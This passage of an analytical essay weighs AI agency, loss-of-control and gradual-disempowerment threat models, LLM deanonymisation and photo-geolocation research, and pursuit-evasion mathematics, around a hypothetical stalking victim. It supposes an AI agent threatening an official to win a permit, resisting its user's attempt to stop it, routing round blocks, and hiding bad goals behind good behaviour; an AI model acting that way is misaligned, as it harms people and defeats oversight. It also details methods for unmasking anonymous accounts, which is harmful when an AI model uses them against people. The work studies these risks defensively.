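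Two of their predictions are specific enough to test. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is relevant to whether an agent could talk Mara's colleague into giving her away, but the phrase "against their own interests" makes it difficult to settle. If an AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, it would clearly be persuasive, but many donors would say they wanted to give.

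## Does the danger depend on the system being an agent?

Narayanan and Kapoor think of AI as a tool, while people who worry about the permit agent think it is dangerous because it acts towards a goal. This disagreement is harder to settle because not every system is clearly a tool or an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, and Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) describes a continuum from a simple thermostat to science-fiction androids. It is more useful to ask how much of an agent a system is, and in what respects, than whether it is one.

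### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective
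- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another, or its predictions reach into the future

One example is a review of the research on some subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system can do all of this when given the topic. This saves the user work, but she no longer decides which papers are relevant.

On this account, running unattended is not enough to make a system an agent. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents because the robots affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues also keep agency separate from responsibility. Just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, the property company can be responsible for what its permit agent does to Mara.

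*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is highest for systems that can split a goal into many subgoals and balance them, or set their own goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

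| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so the scores don't give a single ranking. The scores also depend on what a developer connects to the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for reassessing agents for each deployment. Access to the company's email account made the permit agent much more dangerous to Mara without changing the model.

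The efficacy scale oddly gives a thermostat the same score as Claude with a web browser. A thermostat can do very little, but it acts on the physical world without human help, and the published scoring grid gives any such system a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scale a rough guide and say its weightings may need adjusting, which seems right.

### A test for acting on purpose

Neither list settles whether a system does something in order to bring about a result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test. An agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will stop the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

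Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is in the right-hand square, and otherwise it is on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse goes right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A mouse that turned right out of habit would have looked the same until the change. We therefore can't tell whether a system is acting for a reason by watching it in one setting.

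A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. But a designer who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about most models trained by reinforcement learning, since the finished model keeps its policy but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world.

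One proposal for making recommender systems safer is to score them on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the user model from past clicks, its predictions reflect how people changed after seeing recommended posts. The system would then choose different posts if people changed differently, so it may still be influencing them in a goal-directed way.

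So whether something passes can depend on where we draw its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of agency in general, because someone always has to choose the boundary and decide which changes count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing can be agents. Mara needs to know how quickly the thing pursuing her will change its methods and who would have to be involved, and I don't think she needs this disagreement settled for that.

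The table below applies all three approaches to five systems. It combines directness with autonomy, and planning with goal complexity, because the two in each pair largely overlap. The drone is armed and steers itself after a person has chosen its target. The ratings are rough judgments about typical systems.

| | Thermostat | Face search | Recommender | Homing drone | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
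| Underspecification | Low: a fixed rule sets each action | Some: it learned how to match, but only returns a list | Some: it learned what to show, but only ranks posts | Some: it finds its own path to a given target | High: it gets a goal and works out the steps |
| Directness and autonomy | High: it switches the heating itself | Low: an officer acts on the list | High: nobody checks each feed | High: nobody steers it after launch | Varies: a person may or may not approve each step |
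| Goal-directedness | High: it holds one temperature | Some: training rewarded good matches | High: it ranks by a score | High: it closes in on the target | Fairly high: it works towards the task, with uneven effort |
| Planning and goal complexity | None: it reacts to the current reading | None: each search stands alone | Low for the next click, higher for long-run reward | Low: it plans a short flight | High: it makes and revises subgoals |
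| Efficacy | Small: it heats one building | Indirect: it depends on who uses the list | Wide but indirect: it affects what many people read | Severe: it can kill | Wide: it can use any account it has |
| Generality | One task | One task | One task | A few related tasks | Many kinds of task |
| Kenton's test, system alone | Fails: it keeps heating or cooling by the same rule | Fails: arrests don't change its matches | Usually fails until retrained | Usually fails: it corrects for wind, but not for reversed controls | Often passes: if emails bounce, it can telephone |
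| Kenton's test, with design or training | Passes: the designer would change the rule | Passes for matching only: training follows accuracy | Passes: retraining follows users' responses | Passes: engineers would change the controls | Passes: training follows success at tasks |

Serious harm doesn't require much agency. Face search is barely an agent by any of these measures, yet it played a part in a wrongful stop in Minneapolis and a doubtful arrest in Oregon. The drone can kill with little planning and no breadth. The language-model agent stands out because it can change its methods during a job without an engineer, even if the model stays fixed.

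A model's ability is separate from how fully it uses that ability to pursue a given goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This could be good for Mara, since an agent that will do anything to get a permit is worse than one that rules out some methods. But those models are now more than a year old, and companies have strong reasons to train agents that persist.

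### The old argument for keeping AI as a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A far more advanced tool might calculate the best plan for almost any aim, explain it, and then stop. The property company's software would then show that putting pressure on Mara had a 30% chance of success, and somebody at the company would have to decide whether to threaten her.

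Most employees would refuse, which is an advantage. But that wouldn't protect Mara from the man looking for her, who would willingly use an effective plan. This safeguard also works only if users can understand the plans they approve. If a plan has 400 steps, a busy manager might not notice one that hurts Mara.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that companies would turn tools into agents. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, he argued, so companies that let software act on its own will beat those that don't. He also argued that agents would do the tools' job better, because a system that can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run will learn more than one that relies on a person to choose.

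Chan and colleagues make a similar economic argument. A system with more freedom can also search a wider range of solutions, as when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with a move that had seemed confusing. They add that an army may fear a rival whose weapons don't wait for human decisions. Agency can also emerge without anyone building it in, they write. For example, developers trained language models only to predict text, but adding "let's think step-by-step" to a question made the models much better at multi-step reasoning.

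In 2019, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, proposed a different way to avoid the danger. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Even improving AI could be done by a set of such services. Society would then have the abilities people expect from a superintelligence without a single agent with long-term goals. In the permit case, one service would fill in the forms and another would order the drainage survey. Neither would have the goal of getting the permit, so neither would have a reason to look Mara up.

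The products companies have released since then mostly support Gwern's prediction about the market. By early 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, ChatGPT had plug-ins for email and web browsing, and a program called AutoGPT was chaining calls to GPT-4 to carry out whole tasks on a user's computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that Anthropic then gave Claude 3.5 the ability to view a screen, move the cursor and click, that Microsoft added autonomous agents to its business software, and that Salesforce set a goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025. Salesforce's goal shows that it expected its customers to want agents. Public safety information lagged behind. Only 19.4% of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

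Karnofsky's proposal survives as a setting, since a company can still make an agent ask before it acts.

Drexler's model has a more mixed record. The leading products are general models that do many kinds of work, not collections of narrow services. Individual jobs usually have limits on time and scope, as he recommended, but such limits don't remove the incentive to harm someone. The permit agent's task was small and ended with the month, and that deadline made threatening Mara attractive. Splitting a job among separate services helps only if nothing recombines them. If a manager program assigns work to the services and keeps whichever combination gets permits approved, the whole system passes Kenton's test even if none of its parts do.

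### Harm without an agent that turns on people

Some threat models do not require any AI system to turn against people. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which AI causes several kinds of harm that make one another worse, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and falling wages. The model's claims are that several such harms will occur, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe.

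Suppose one gang steals a year of license plate readings but can't analyze them, while another has software that can infer people's secrets but no data on where they go. Either gang alone can do limited damage. Together they can find everyone who parks outside a particular clinic each week and blackmail them.

Bales assumes that there will be no "insatiable" agents, such as the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips, but he does expect more ordinary ones, including drones that pursue a target flexibly and AI chief executives. He claims only that a polycrisis, in which several crises interact, is plausible enough to examine, much as NASA studies ways a mission might fail. He doesn't estimate how likely these interactions are to end in catastrophe, and he deliberately leaves out scenarios in which AI strengthens defences more than attacks.

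Another worry is that society will come to be run by systems that each optimise something easy to measure. A police force might use software to reduce reported crime, and the easiest way to do that may be to make crimes harder to report. If organisations that pursue measurable targets outgrow the rest, they will control more and more of what happens, even though nobody wanted the targets for their own sake.

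I am not convinced that narrow systems could cause a catastrophe this way. Software could easily discourage reports for a month, but to keep them down for ten years it would have to anticipate the surveys, journalists and angry victims who contradicted it, and find ways to stop them. That takes broad understanding and long-term planning, so the software would be a capable agent with a bad objective. Developers could perhaps train a system that understands the world this well to follow a vaguer instruction, such as making people safer. But they pick systems by results they can check, and a system that only makes the results look good may pass the same checks. Still, people can put far more effort into investigating a system in use than into marking each training example, so they have a fair chance of noticing such a system. The recommender experiments suggest that smaller harms don't require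 this kind of planning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden takeover or coordinated power-seeking by AI. It says large institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because economies and states need human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers.

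If AI does the work more cheaply, people's influence over companies and governments weakens. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Workers lose their wages and their power to strike or boycott. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. People could try to use politics to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from the change would spend money on politics too.

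Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say, from a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The mild version could be hard to notice. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of income fell from 60% to 12%, their income would double (from 0.6 to 1.2 times the size of the original economy), but they would direct only about an eighth of economic activity.

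The argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all kinds of mental work, which is a much larger claim than saying an agent can finish a week-long programming task. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed most of their staff, the feedback would be much weaker. People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies or voting for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures could keep people well off, but doubt that the measures would keep people in charge.

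This account also involves agents, since an AI system that hires staff and chooses investments without step-by-step instructions scores highly on Chan's characteristics. But on this account, people could lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, Mara's planning department might replace her with software that approves applications. No one would then have a reason to threaten her, because she could no longer refuse anything.

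### The threat models side by side

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single defining event. The other threats have more definite starting points. Much of the effort to manage gradual loss of control would have to come after companies had deployed their systems.

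| | Whose aim? | Ability needed | Access needed | Early warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a tool | The user's | Often modest: matching, searching or writing | Data about the target | Searches for a person with no work reason behind them |
| Harmful optimisation | The company's, through a measure that leaves out the harm | Predicting how people respond | Many users and a record of what they do | The score rises while users say they are worse off |
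| Loss of control | The agent's version of its task | Planning, finding ways round obstacles, avoiding correction | Accounts, tools and ways to reach people | Steps against a person that nobody requested, or attempts to get round a block |
| Accumulated harm | Many separate aims, none of them to cause the result | Doing many jobs cheaply and well | A place in hiring, investment, media and government | People make fewer of the decisions, or failures in one area spread to others |

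A case can move from one row to another. The man's agent is a case of misuse while it follows his orders. If he tries to stop it but it keeps writing to Mara's former colleagues, it becomes a case of loss of control.

### What would show that agency adds a danger of its own

Tools can already do serious harm, so the open question is whether agency adds any danger beyond that of better software with more access. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same permit task and data under two conditions, one where it acts freely and one where an employee approves or rejects each step it proposes. If far fewer officials receive threats in the second condition, letting the system act directly adds danger. If the employees approve nearly everything, the main problem is the plans themselves, and a tool would be almost as bad. The researchers should count threats per permit as well as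 in total, because an agent working alone will get through many more applications.

A second experiment could build on Kenton's test. In half the runs, the researchers would tell the agent that a colleague has taken over Mara's file. If the agent then stops writing to Mara and starts investigating the colleague, it is pressuring whoever is obstructing it. If it keeps writing to Mara, it is probably repeating a pattern it picked up in training, which is still bad for her but should be easier to block. The researchers could also close the agent's email account and see whether it looks for another way to reach her.

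*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with bad goals could behave well whenever that served those goals, and recommends examining the model's internal representations as well as its behavior. Good behavior in these experiments would therefore be weaker evidence about a system's goals than bad behavior.

The strongest evidence against a distinct danger from agents would be a record of real incidents in which harm depended almost entirely on the data and accounts the system could access, and hardly at all on whether a person approved its steps. Limiting access would then protect Mara about equally well from the man, an immigration officer and the permit agent.

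## Can a machine find someone who does not want to be found?

Keeping the man out of private databases protects Mara only if he can't find her from public information. That depends on how many facts about her are public and whether anyone can connect them.

### How few facts it takes

Information theory measures facts in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could be the one you want, so a fact that is true of a fraction p of people is worth

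bits = log₂(1/p)

There are about 8.2 billion people in the world, and halving that number 33 times leaves about one, so it takes roughly 33 bits of information to single somebody out. A birthday without the year provides 8.5 bits, because one person in 365 shares it. Living in a particular city of 500,000 people provides 14, sex provides 1, and an occupation held by one person in a thousand provides 10. Together, these facts provide 33.5 bits.

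That is only just enough to identify Mara. Suppose her new town has 500,000 people, half of them women. About 685 of the women share her birthday. If one person in a thousand is a town planner, we would expect about 0.7 planners among those women by chance, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one other woman fits the description. If one woman in 50 climbs, adding that Mara climbs lowers the chance to about 1%.

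The bits can be added only if the facts are independent. If the town is a regional capital where one person in 200 is a planner, her occupation provides 7.6 bits instead of 10. Learning that she works in a planning department adds almost nothing once you know she is a planner. Even 40 bits are useless to the man unless he can find a list, a web page or a person that connects those facts to where she is.

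Researchers were making such connections long before language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts three well-known results. Latanya Sweeney showed that a ZIP code, a full date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

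The Netflix method gave extra weight to films that few people had rated, because a match on an obscure film is stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person than a match on a blockbuster. It worked because the data came in tables. Most of what people reveal online is in ordinary sentences, and a skilled investigator needed so long to go through them that few targets were worth the effort.

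Language models can read the sentences, and can also do the older kind of matching without a purpose-built algorithm. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two slightly inaccurate ratings from one Netflix user and asked them to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the Netflix method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

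Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006 without names. It named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the agent would probably identify a much smaller share of people from ordinary search histories.

### Putting names to accounts

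Deanonymisation means linking an account or record that carries no real name to the person behind it. Its success is measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the names given that are correct. Recall is the number of people correctly named as a share of all those who could have been found. An attacker can usually raise precision by giving no answer when unsure, but this lowers recall. Low recall makes the man less likely to find Mara, but low precision puts other women in danger because he might mistake them for her.

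Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, then gave an agent with web search a description drawn from each user's posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87. This means that 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and that it correctly identified 67% of all the users (its recall). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

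It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics, with 5 mistakes, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, with 1 mistake. Many in the second group had discussed software engineering only in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project.

In all these cases, the researchers had hidden the identities themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic provided a more realistic target when it published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to describe published work and matched 6 to particular publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the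 search.

Lermen and colleagues then used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, a precision of 82%. They had to check the names by hand against the transcripts, so the true figure is uncertain. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

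Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%).

According to Lermen and colleagues, the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and the main change is that the search costs less. The man could always have hired an investigator to look for Mara. Now he may not need one, and somebody with no particular target could try to identify the people behind a thousand accounts for a few thousand dollars.

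### Searching 89,000 accounts

An agent that roams the web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a system with four separate stages:

- Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal.
- Search: a program turns each summary into a vector, much as face search does with a photograph, and lists the candidates with the most similar vectors.
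- Reason: a language model compares the likeliest candidates in detail and picks one or none.
- Calibrate: the system rates its confidence in each match and drops those below a threshold.

In the main test, the system started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The man is in a similar position, since he knows Mara's name and might want to find an account she keeps under another one. At 99% precision, the system's recall was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since search alone reached 4.4%. Elsewhere, the researchers give 33.0% for what appears to be the same test but don't explain the difference.

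The system did much worse when it had only people's opinions about films. In a test of matching 9,781 Reddit users' comments in the largest film forum with their comments in smaller ones, its recall was only 2.8% at 99% precision. Recall was much higher for people who had revealed more. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

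Changing usernames may not help much either. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two parts a year apart, as if each person had left one account and opened another. From a pool of 10,000, the system linked the two parts for about a third of the users, and 99% of its matches were correct.

Real platforms have far more users than that. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

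recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of candidates, so the percentage falls by about 9 points with each tenfold increase. The line gives 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. The 27% figure is little more than a guess, because 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest pool tested.

These results also assume that everyone the attacker looks for is in the pool. If Mara has no second account, any match is a mistake. The general formula is

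precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who are in the pool and T is the recall. M is how often the system picks the wrong account for somebody who is there, and F is how often it picks one for somebody who isn't. Imagine that T is 50%, M is zero and F is 1%. If all the targets are in the pool, every match is right. If only 10 out of 1,000 are, the system finds 5 of them and makes about 10 false matches, so two thirds of its answers are wrong. A face-scanning camera has the same problem when hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist.

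Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would correctly identify about 9% of the targets who had one, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct. The evidence for this is thin. To be that precise, the system could make a false match for only about one in a million of the people who had no match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no false matches among them, its true rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

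### What a careful person can gain

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in these tests were probably easier to find than most. Somebody who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts a person deliberately keeps separate. The researchers expect recall to be lower for other people but see no reason why wrong guesses should be more common.

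Even if the number of wrong guesses did not rise, the agent's answers could become much less reliable. If it correctly named 10 of 338 careful people instead of 226, and still named 25 wrongly, its precision would fall from 90% to 29%. The confidence threshold would prevent this only if the system's confidence fell as much as its accuracy did.

In October 2026, Wen and Li published a test with newer models. They used a language model to write 822 imaginary interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five used models that anyone can download.

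Finding the right page was the hard part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the most successful set-up brought up the name in only 53% of the interviews. Mara's best protection is therefore to have no public page that connects her name with the facts the man knows. Deleting a page may not be enough for somebody well known, because three of the models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as estimates for the whole population, because everyone in the test had put a lot about themselves online.

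Removing names from a text does little to hide a person's identity. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Masking names and similar identifiers reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%. Replacing revealing details with false ones reduced it to 34%, although some models discounted the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

More thorough rewriting can protect people much better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) studied 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that agents had been able to trace to one person or a small group. After software masked names and similar identifiers, three attacking models could still trace between 26 and 40 of them. After a language model looked for revealing combinations of facts and made those passages vaguer, the attacking models could trace between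 0 and 7. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information that a researcher might want.

This helps anyone about to publish an interview more than it helps Mara. She can make her own posts vaguer, but she can't edit the planning department's staff page or the climbing club's newsletter.

### Where a photograph was taken

AI models can work out where a photograph was taken, even without location data in the file, from clues such as building styles, plants, street signs, number plates and rubbish bins. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes, and asked models where each one was taken. They counted a guess as precise if it was within 564 metres, a distance taken from California's privacy law.

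GPT-5 managed this for 17.4% of the pictures and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for people with little experience of the task. When GPT-5 gave a usable answer, it was typically about 4 km out, compared with 37 km for the people. The models did worse on pictures taken at private homes than on portraits taken in public. The photographers deliberately included house numbers and number plates in some scenes, so ordinary selfies may be harder to place. But these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better.

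Specialised systems can handle far more pictures. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares a photograph with about 4 million others with known locations, then checks the most likely places against street-level images taken nearby. On a standard set of internet photographs, it placed 20.5% within 1 km of where they were taken and 47.4% within 25 km. It takes a tenth of a second per picture, so it could process a thousand in under two minutes.

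The system can only answer with a place that is already in its collection. The test photographs, like the collection, came from Flickr, which has more pictures of English-speaking and crowded places. In a harder test on street-level images taken at least 1 km from any training picture, a version built for such images placed 35.6% of them within 25 km of the correct location. Chuzhoy and colleagues have not released the trained model, partly because stalkers could use it.

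An estimate that is off by 25 km would not lead the man to Mara's front door, but it could show him which town to search. Knowing the right city provided 14 of the 33 bits in the arithmetic above. Several photographs would also help him more than one, because the right guesses fall close together while the wrong ones are often scattered.

### From a name to an address

Most of this research tries to find the name behind an account. The man already knows Mara's name and wants to know where she is now. Facts that identify her, such as her birthday, stay true for life, but facts about her location go out of date when she moves. Photographs from before the move point to the town she left. He needs at least one recent trace, such as a post under another name, a staff list or a picture from the climbing club. Face search or phone-location data could supply one if he had access to them.

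The experiments test parts of this search separately, and none measures the whole route from a name to a current address. The LinkedIn test starts with a known person and looks for their hidden account. Posts on that account might reveal the new town, and photographs might narrow it to a neighbourhood. But each step adds another chance of failure. If the search had three steps and each worked half the time, independently of the others, it would succeed one time in eight.

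Researchers don't know how exposed a careful person is, largely because they need to know who is behind an account to score an attack, and careful people don't publish that. A better test would recruit volunteers who already take precautions. Lermen and colleagues list abuse survivors among those who depend on anonymity, and some survivors might agree to take part if an independent body held their names and addresses under strict safeguards. The study would also need ordinary users for comparison, and some people with no hidden account so that researchers could count false matches.

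Agents and human investigators would start with the same facts and budget. The researchers would record separately whether each found a hidden account, the right town and the current address, and how many strangers they mistook for a volunteer. If the agents found none of 300 careful volunteers, the true rate of finding such people would very probably be below 1%. If they found careful volunteers nearly as often as ordinary users, the precautions would be doing little good. Repeating the search a few months after some of the volunteers had moved would show how quickly people leave a new trail.

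## Can a machine catch or outwit someone who resists?

The people in the deanonymisation tests did not respond to the search. Someone who knows she is being followed can run, hide, lay false trails or refuse to talk, and the pursuer then has to adjust. Mathematicians have studied the physical version of this contest since the 1950s, and their results help show which apparent advantages matter.

### A runner and a drone

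Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and starts 130 metres behind a woman who can sprint at 7 metres per second. If she runs directly away from it, the gap shrinks by 13 metres every second and the drone reaches her in 10 seconds. It would reach her in 6.5 seconds if she stood still, so sprinting gains her only 3.5 seconds.

Her chance lies in turning. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, the tightest circle it can fly at full speed has a radius of

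r = v² / a = 20² / 10 = 40 metres

She can turn almost on the spot, so her best move is to wait until the drone is about 14 metres away and then dash at right angles to its path. In the 0.7 seconds before it draws level, she covers 5 metres, while the drone, turning as hard as it can, shifts only 2.5 metres sideways and misses her by about the same distance.

In general, the widest miss she can force is

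r × (√(1 − k²) + k × arcsin k − 1)

where k is her speed divided by the drone's, here 0.35, and the angle is in radians. If the drone can hit her from further away than this, it will always catch her on open ground. If it can't, she can keep dodging forever. This is the answer to the "homicidal chauffeur" problem, which Rufus Isaacs posed at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. A fast car that turns badly tries to run over a slow pedestrian who turns well, and the mathematics also applies to missiles.

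Flying more slowly doesn't help the drone much. At 10 metres per second its turning circle shrinks to 10 metres, but she has more time to move, and the widest miss is still about 2.6 metres. Doubling its sideways acceleration would halve the miss. After a miss at full speed, the drone needs about 6 seconds to turn round, and she can run 44 metres in that time, perhaps to a doorway.

On open ground, she would probably lose. The formula overstates her chances, since it assumes that she changes direction instantly and never tires. A drone with four rotors can also brake and fly sideways, which a car can't, and a drone with explosives doesn't have to touch her.

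According to *Operator-Theoretic Methods for Differential Games* (2025), mathematicians took 17 years to solve the homicidal chauffeur problem completely, and the best move in more realistic versions is essentially impossible to calculate in real time. But *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) points out that if one player knows the other's rule for moving, the game becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. So a runner who always dodges left is much easier to catch, and a drone that follows a fixed rule is easier to dodge.

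### Hiding in the dark

Isaacs also described a game in which a monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room. Neither knows where the other is until they are close enough for the monster to catch her. Shmuel Gal solved it in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random spot, stay there for a while, then go to another random spot chosen independently of the first. The monster should divide the room into narrow strips and search them in a random order.

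Random moves help because the monster can no longer rule out places it has already searched. If Mara stays in one of ten towns and the man searches a different town each day, he will find her after 5.5 days on average, and never more than ten. If she moves to a randomly chosen town every night, he has a one in ten chance each day however long he has been looking, so he needs 10 days on average and may need far longer. Moving in a fixed order would be a mistake, because he could work out the order and wait for her.

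But moving can also give her away. If each move carries a separate 10% chance of leaving a trace that leads him to her the next day, her daily risk rises from 10% to 19%, and he finds her after 5.3 days on average, slightly sooner than if she had stayed where she was. Real moves leave traces such as rental applications and new staff pages, so someone in Mara's position should move much less often than the princess does.

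Moving at random also stops helping if the pursuer can look everywhere at once. Ten searchers, one in each town, will find her on the first day whatever she does. Having more pursuers helps even when they can see her. On a ring road, one pursuer who is no faster than she is can follow her forever without catching her, but two going in opposite directions will trap her. Software is easy to copy, so this is an advantage for a machine, at least in places where the copies can look.

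### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim that machines have hunted people on their own comes from a UN panel of experts' March 2021 report on the civil war in Libya. In 2020, forces of the UN-backed government pushed back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that remotely operated aircraft or autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2, "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the passage.

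The panel didn't say that a drone killed somebody without human supervision. It listed several kinds of weapon together, and didn't establish which caused which casualties or whether the Kargu-2s were working without a link at the time. In an article that Rešlová also reprints, Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, partly because the same battle involved missiles and howitzers. The Kargu-2's maker, STM, denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. That is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising, in which the company said that onboard algorithms let the drone respond to moving targets, including people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*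 (2021) also describes it as able to select and attack people by itself.

Even if the panel's account is accurate, it is weak evidence about people who resist. The panel said that Haftar's units had neither the training nor the motivation to defend themselves against the new weapons and usually fled in disorder, which put them in much the same position as the woman who runs in a straight line.

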